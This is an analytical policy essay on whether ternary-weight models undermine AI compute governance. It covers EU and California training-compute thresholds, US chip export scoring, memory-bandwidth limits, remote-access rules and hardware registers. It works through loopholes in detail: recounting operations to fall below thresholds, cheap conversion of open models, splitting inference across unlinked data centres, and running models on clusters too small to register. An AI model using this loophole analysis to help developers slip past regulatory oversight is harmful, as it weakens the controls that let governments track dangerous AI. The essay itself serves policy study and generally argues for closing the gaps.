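Supporters of wide access can point to the rising cost of frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, the best models may become available only to people and organisations with large budgets. A few companies, and the governments that can pressure them, would then decide who may use these models and could read what everyone asks them. Models that people run themselves limit that power. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also adapt open models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Many people who need defensive tools have little money. A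 small hospital could check its software with a local model without sending its code to anyone. Criminal groups with funding can rent or buy hardware, so keeping models off personal computers would mostly restrict everyone else.

Each argument is strong for a different kind of capability. In computer security, a model that finds a flaw can often help fix it, so wide access helps defenders as well as attackers if the defenders have time to install the fixes. In biology, designing a pathogen may take days and developing a vaccine much longer, so the number of people able to try matters more. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the decision to publish the weights matters far more than how many bits they use. Ternary weights might let such a model run on home computers some months earlier, but a 4-bit copy could run on rented servers the day the weights were released.

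## Do controls on chips and training compute still work if inference becomes cheap?

The main legal controls on AI computing are based on either the number of operations used in training or how fast a chip does arithmetic. Ternary weights barely change how much arithmetic training takes, so these controls remain mostly effective for training. They are less effective for inference, because ternary weights reduce the fast memory a capable model needs.

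*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through hardware. Large-scale training and deployment need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A government can stop someone from getting a chip much more easily than from copying data or a finished model. Officials can also measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking.

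A laptop that runs a 27-billion-parameter ternary model is hard to detect and easy to obtain. The case for compute governance was always about large-scale activity, so the effect of cheap inference on a control depends on whether that control works only when the activity is large.

### Thresholds for training

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Their developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold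 of 10^26 operations.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters passes the EU threshold after about 24 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 240 trillion. Training BitNet 2B4T took around 5 × 10^22 operations, about 1/200 of the EU threshold. Qwen3.8 27B, the base of the latest Bonsai models, took about 2.9 × 10^24 by the earlier estimate. It would be below both thresholds at 16 bits too, so ternary weights are not the reason its ternary version falls outside the laws.

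### How does a ternary addition count?

The EU act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this excludes adding 8-bit integers, which the wording "integer or floating-point" covers. The now-abolished US export control on model weights was broader still, counting "computational operations" of any kind, also with a threshold of 10^26 (Mondaq, *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips*, 2025).

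The difference hardly matters today because BitNet's training still runs on ordinary floating-point multiplications, so a developer would count every operation under any of these laws. The table shows how many operations each weight would need per training token if training software instead added and subtracted, and skipped the 42% of weights that are zero in BitNet 2B4T.

| Step | Standard training | Additions only, zeros skipped | The same, floating point only |
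|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the prediction | 2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Gradients for the activations | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gradients for the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The last step stays the same because it multiplies activations by high-precision gradients. A developer could therefore claim a reduction by a factor of at most about 1.9 under the American wording and 2.3 under a literal reading of the European wording. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations by standard accounting could then fall just below the EU threshold.

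I doubt a regulator would accept this.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training compute from the number and speed of the chips they used, or from the model's size and amount of training data, using the standard formula, which ignores numerical precision. The EU definition leaves out integer operations, and adding them would be the simplest way to close that gap.

### Conversion and trial answers

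Conversion is a bigger problem for these thresholds than their wording. Suppose a company publishes a 16-bit model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and a second company converts it to ternary weights using 1% as many operations. The first company has duties under the EU act. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second normally becomes responsible for a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. California's law counts later modifications along with the original training, but it places duties on developers who themselves used enough compute to pass the threshold.

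A longer conversion could exceed the European threshold. By Dremov and colleagues' formula, a model trained as long as Llama 3 70B should spend 38% of all its tokens on low-precision training, equal to 61% of the tokens used in the 16-bit stage. Current conversions seem to use far less. The European rule makes sense if conversion leaves a model's risks unchanged, but nobody has published good evidence on whether safety training survives it.

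Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the model generates many trial answers and the developer trains it on some of them. If a 27-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on 1 trillion, generation takes about 5.4 × 10^23 operations and training 1.6 × 10^23. Leaving out generation would reduce the total by more than three-quarters. The EU act's recitals include the generation of synthetic training data in training compute, which suggests that trial answers count. California's law includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which of its operations to count.

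Ternary weights don't greatly change this count, but they reduce the memory needed to generate the answers. A developer could generate more of them on cheaper chips outside the main training cluster, where an inspector might not look.

### Are thresholds still worth having?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter because training compute is roughly related to capability and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine, then rely on other evidence to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also treats thresholds as an imperfect but easy way to identify models in advance, and recommends closing the loopholes instead of dropping the thresholds.

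Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for regulators to rely on compute thresholds. Small models increasingly outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model after training in ways that a count of training compute doesn't include.

Converted models support Hooker's argument against compute thresholds, mainly because small models have become so good. Bonsai 2.5 fixes 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, although its training probably took less than a third of the operations in the EU threshold. The 16-bit Qwen model does slightly better with almost the same training compute, so ternary weights add little to the evidence against the threshold.

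A threshold on raw training operations can cover a natively ternary model earlier than its capability justifies. By Vaidhya and colleagues' formulas, a ternary model in a long run can need more than three times as much text as a 16-bit one to reach the same loss. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms. By that measure, such a run would count for less than a third of its operations.

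### How the US scores a chip

American export controls score chips by their total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the export-control office of the Commerce Department:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

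MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as manufacturers do on datasheets.

The controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover data-centre chips with a lower TPP if their performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres, is high enough. The minimum density is 1.6 for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, and 3.2 for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. Chips that aren't designed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The table shows scores for a data-centre chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second.

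| Longest number in the multiplication | TPP | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16,000 | yes |
| 8 bits | 8,000 | yes |
| 4 bits | 4,000 | yes, if its logic area is 2,500 mm² or less |
| 2 bits | 2,000 | yes, if its logic area is 625 mm² or less |

The last row does not give ternary models a way around the controls, because the bureau defines bit length as that of the largest input to the multiplication. BitNet combines ternary weights with 8-bit activations, so a chip built for it would score 8,000. BitNet designs with smaller activations still use 4 bits. Adding a 2-bit mode to an ordinary chip wouldn't lower its score, because the bureau uses the highest score.

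The formula also reflects how chip designers trade precision for speed. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits can often do about 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, so it scores about 8,000 either way.

Skipping zeros is a more plausible advantage. The bureau scores chips on dense matrices, in which no entries are skipped. A chip that skipped BitNet's zeros perfectly would match a dense chip 1.7 times as fast, with no increase in its score. Real gains are smaller, as with the sparse models discussed earlier.

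### A chip that cannot multiply

The rule doesn't address chips that only add and subtract. One could argue that such a chip still computes A × B + C, with B limited to -1, 0 and +1, so its TPP should be calculated like any other chip's. One could also argue that its TPP is zero because it has no multiplier and so performs no multiply operations. The bureau's list of covered chips includes custom chips and processors that compute inside memory, so an unusual design doesn't by itself exempt a chip, but the list doesn't specify how to calculate TPP for a chip without a multiplier.

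Such a chip would be useful only for inference, mainly in busy data centres, where it could save the most energy.

A Chinese company that designed an addition-only chip would still need a factory to make it. The rules require chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The 2025 rule let factories rebut this in several ways, such as by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A rule from November 2026 narrows these options for designers in China and several other countries, who must now generally have approved or authorised status, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This check starts from how advanced the chip is and who designed it, so it also works for addition-only chips, but it can't stop a factory in China that needs no American permission.

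### Limits on memory

Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth usually limits decoding for one user. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, had a TPP of only about 2,400 but could read 4 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100, which is far faster at arithmetic. A chip like this is good for generating answers even though it is poor for training.

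The United States now considers memory bandwidth when it reviews chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. NVIDIA's H200 meets both limits. Faster chips face a presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, and the total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers.

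The weight format changes the effect of a bandwidth limit much more than that of a TPP limit. The table gives the theoretical decoding speed for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model on a chip at the 6,500 GB per second limit, assuming the model fits in the chip's memory. The last column also accounts for the 42.9 GB cache of a 128,000-token text.

| Weights | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
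| 16-bit | 46 tokens/s | 36 tokens/s |
| 4-bit with scales | 175 | 81 |
| Ternary, two-bit storage | 371 | 108 |

Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit weights makes the chip up to 3.8 times as useful for this purpose, and switching to ternary weights multiplies that by at most another 2.1. A regulator who set the limit with 16-bit models in mind would have underestimated what the chip can do, mostly because of 4-bit weights.

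A separate control covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. The HBM stack described earlier, at 1,638 GB per second, would need an area of 819 square millimetres to fall outside this control, many times the area of a real stack. HBM packaged with a processor falls under the chip rules instead.

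Smaller weights let a model run adequately on slower memory. With ordinary graphics memory that supplies 500 GB per second, the same 70-billion-parameter model could generate at most 3.6 tokens per second at 16 bits, 13 at 4 bits and 29 with ternary weights. One person could work comfortably with the ternary version. A company with thousands of customers would still want HBM, because the caches for customers' conversations don't shrink with the weights.

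Training doesn't get the same memory savings. At 12 bytes per weight, the latent weights and optimizer averages for this model would take up 840 GB, 48 times as much as the finished ternary weights, and gradients and activations would add to that. An HBM shortage therefore makes a ternary model about as hard to train as a 16-bit one.

### BitCPM-CANN and Huawei's chips

OpenBMB trained its BitCPM-CANN models on Huawei's Ascend chips, which China developed partly in response to export controls. The models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, retained most of the performance of their 16-bit versions. These results do not by themselves show that ternary weights let Chinese developers work around the controls.

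The project does show that developers can train ternary models on Ascend hardware with working software, without NVIDIA's programming tools. That matters because moving a training method to a different kind of chip can take a lot of engineering.

But the training probably took little compute. If OpenBMB converted the 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the training took about 4.8 × 10^21 operations. Sixty-four chips that each sustained 100 trillion operations per second could finish it in nine days. Even native training on 10 trillion tokens would use about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

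Export controls try to limit how many powerful chips Chinese companies can use at once, and this project is too small to be much of a test of that limit. Ternary weights also didn't reduce OpenBMB's need for training chips, because the rounding made training slightly slower. To judge how independent the Ascend chips are of foreign suppliers, one would need to know who made their logic and memory, which the project doesn't show.

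Other evidence suggests that the limit still matters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them, and they would have less reason to do either if Ascend chips were plentiful and good enough.

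BitCPM-CANN provides more evidence about inference. A ternary model needs less memory and bandwidth, so a country with few advanced chips could serve more people on weaker domestic ones. A useful test would compare how many users an Ascend server can support with ternary and 4-bit versions of the same model.

### Renting instead of buying

A company that can't buy controlled chips can rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026, and covers computing power for both training and running advanced models.

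Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The rule also covers data centres that start serving such companies later. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train or supply models for those companies.

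The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. At 16 bits, that is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilization, a company could perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU threshold for a single model. The rule therefore leaves little room for unlicensed frontier training. But converting a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take only 15 hours at the same rate.

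If the company ran the same chips in groups of eight, they could hold about 44,000 simultaneous conversations of 4,000 tokens with a 4-bit, 70-billion-parameter model. Ternary weights would raise that only slightly, to about 45,400. So the threshold allows a fair amount of inference with either kind of weights.

Inference is easier than training to divide among sites, because separate copies of a model can answer different customers without communicating, while the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Data centres that share a chatbot company's traffic might count as linked, but they might not if the company rented them from unconnected providers, each of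 which would see only its own share of the traffic.

The rule also has problems unrelated to precision. ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and doubts that the government will enforce it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale questions the rule's legal basis, because the bureau had asked Congress to extend its powers to remote access.

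The amount of compute China gets through remote access is also uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. In April, using an earlier version of its model, ChinaTalk estimated the overall share at more than a third.

### Inference as the thing to govern

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the effect of growing inference on regulation depends on where developers use it. If they use it mainly after release, by letting models reason for longer, regulators can no longer use a threshold on training compute to judge how capable the deployed system is. If they use it inside the laboratory to train better models, the effects are harder to predict and could include a form of recursive self-improvement.

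Ord also expects that heavy use of inference after release will make open weights less important, presumably because a free copy is little use to someone who can't afford to run it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

That 2026 paper argues that small models can match larger ones by reasoning for longer or trying more answers, so malicious users may turn to open models instead of trying to break the safeguards of closed ones.

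The two positions differ on who can pay for the extra inference. Ternary weights slightly support the second position, because they make each token cheaper to generate on a small machine. But running thousands of attempts at once still takes a data centre, so Ord's point holds for the most demanding tasks.

Governments could require cloud companies to report large customers. The January 2026 policy on exports to China already does this in part. Exporters must list remote users in China and several other countries, and data centres that rent out the chips must check who their customers are. These checks apply whether customers train models or only run them. Customers need permission to share weights trained on the chips with anyone outside the licence. A ternary file would be easier to smuggle out than a 16-bit one because it is smaller, but either fits on a portable drive.

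Other proposals would register the hardware. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement that would require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by computing power. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3 needs 19 H100s at 4 bits but only 10 with ternary weights, so a ternary version could run on a cluster small enough to go unregistered.

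Chips with more memory could also keep an operator under that threshold without ternary weights. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so 11 H200s could hold the 4-bit version. A register meant to cover inference should therefore count memory and bandwidth as well as operations.

### Tests of capability and duties on developers

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of counting operations or bits. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users. A test of hacking ability would work the same way on a ternary model and a 16-bit one.

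But testing can only happen once a model exists, and someone must first choose which of thousands of models to test. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that training thresholds are useful for this first selection but not enough alone. It also criticizes the limited collaboration between engineers who design ways to verify or monitor inference and people who propose legal duties for it.

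The results also depend on how hard the testers try. An agent with good tools and many attempts can find software flaws that the model alone misses, so a model that passes a test with a small inference budget may be dangerous with a larger one. If ternary weights make each attempt cheaper, testers should allow for more attempts.

Test results for the original model may not apply to a converted one. Bonsai 2 failed every DeepSWE task, so a regulator relying on the results of its 16-bit original would have overestimated its abilities. If a conversion weakened a model's refusals, the original's results would instead understate its risk. Testing every conversion in full would be expensive, but a short screening test could show which ones need further testing.

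Laws can instead place duties on companies, whatever models they build. California partly does this with its revenue threshold of $500 million. A large company can't escape such a duty by changing its models' number format, and it usually has the staff to run tests and report incidents. But revenue is a poor measure of a particular model's risk, and a small company can convert a powerful open model in a few days. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these companies, along with universities and hobbyists whose models pose little danger, but it still wouldn't reach the people who download the weights.
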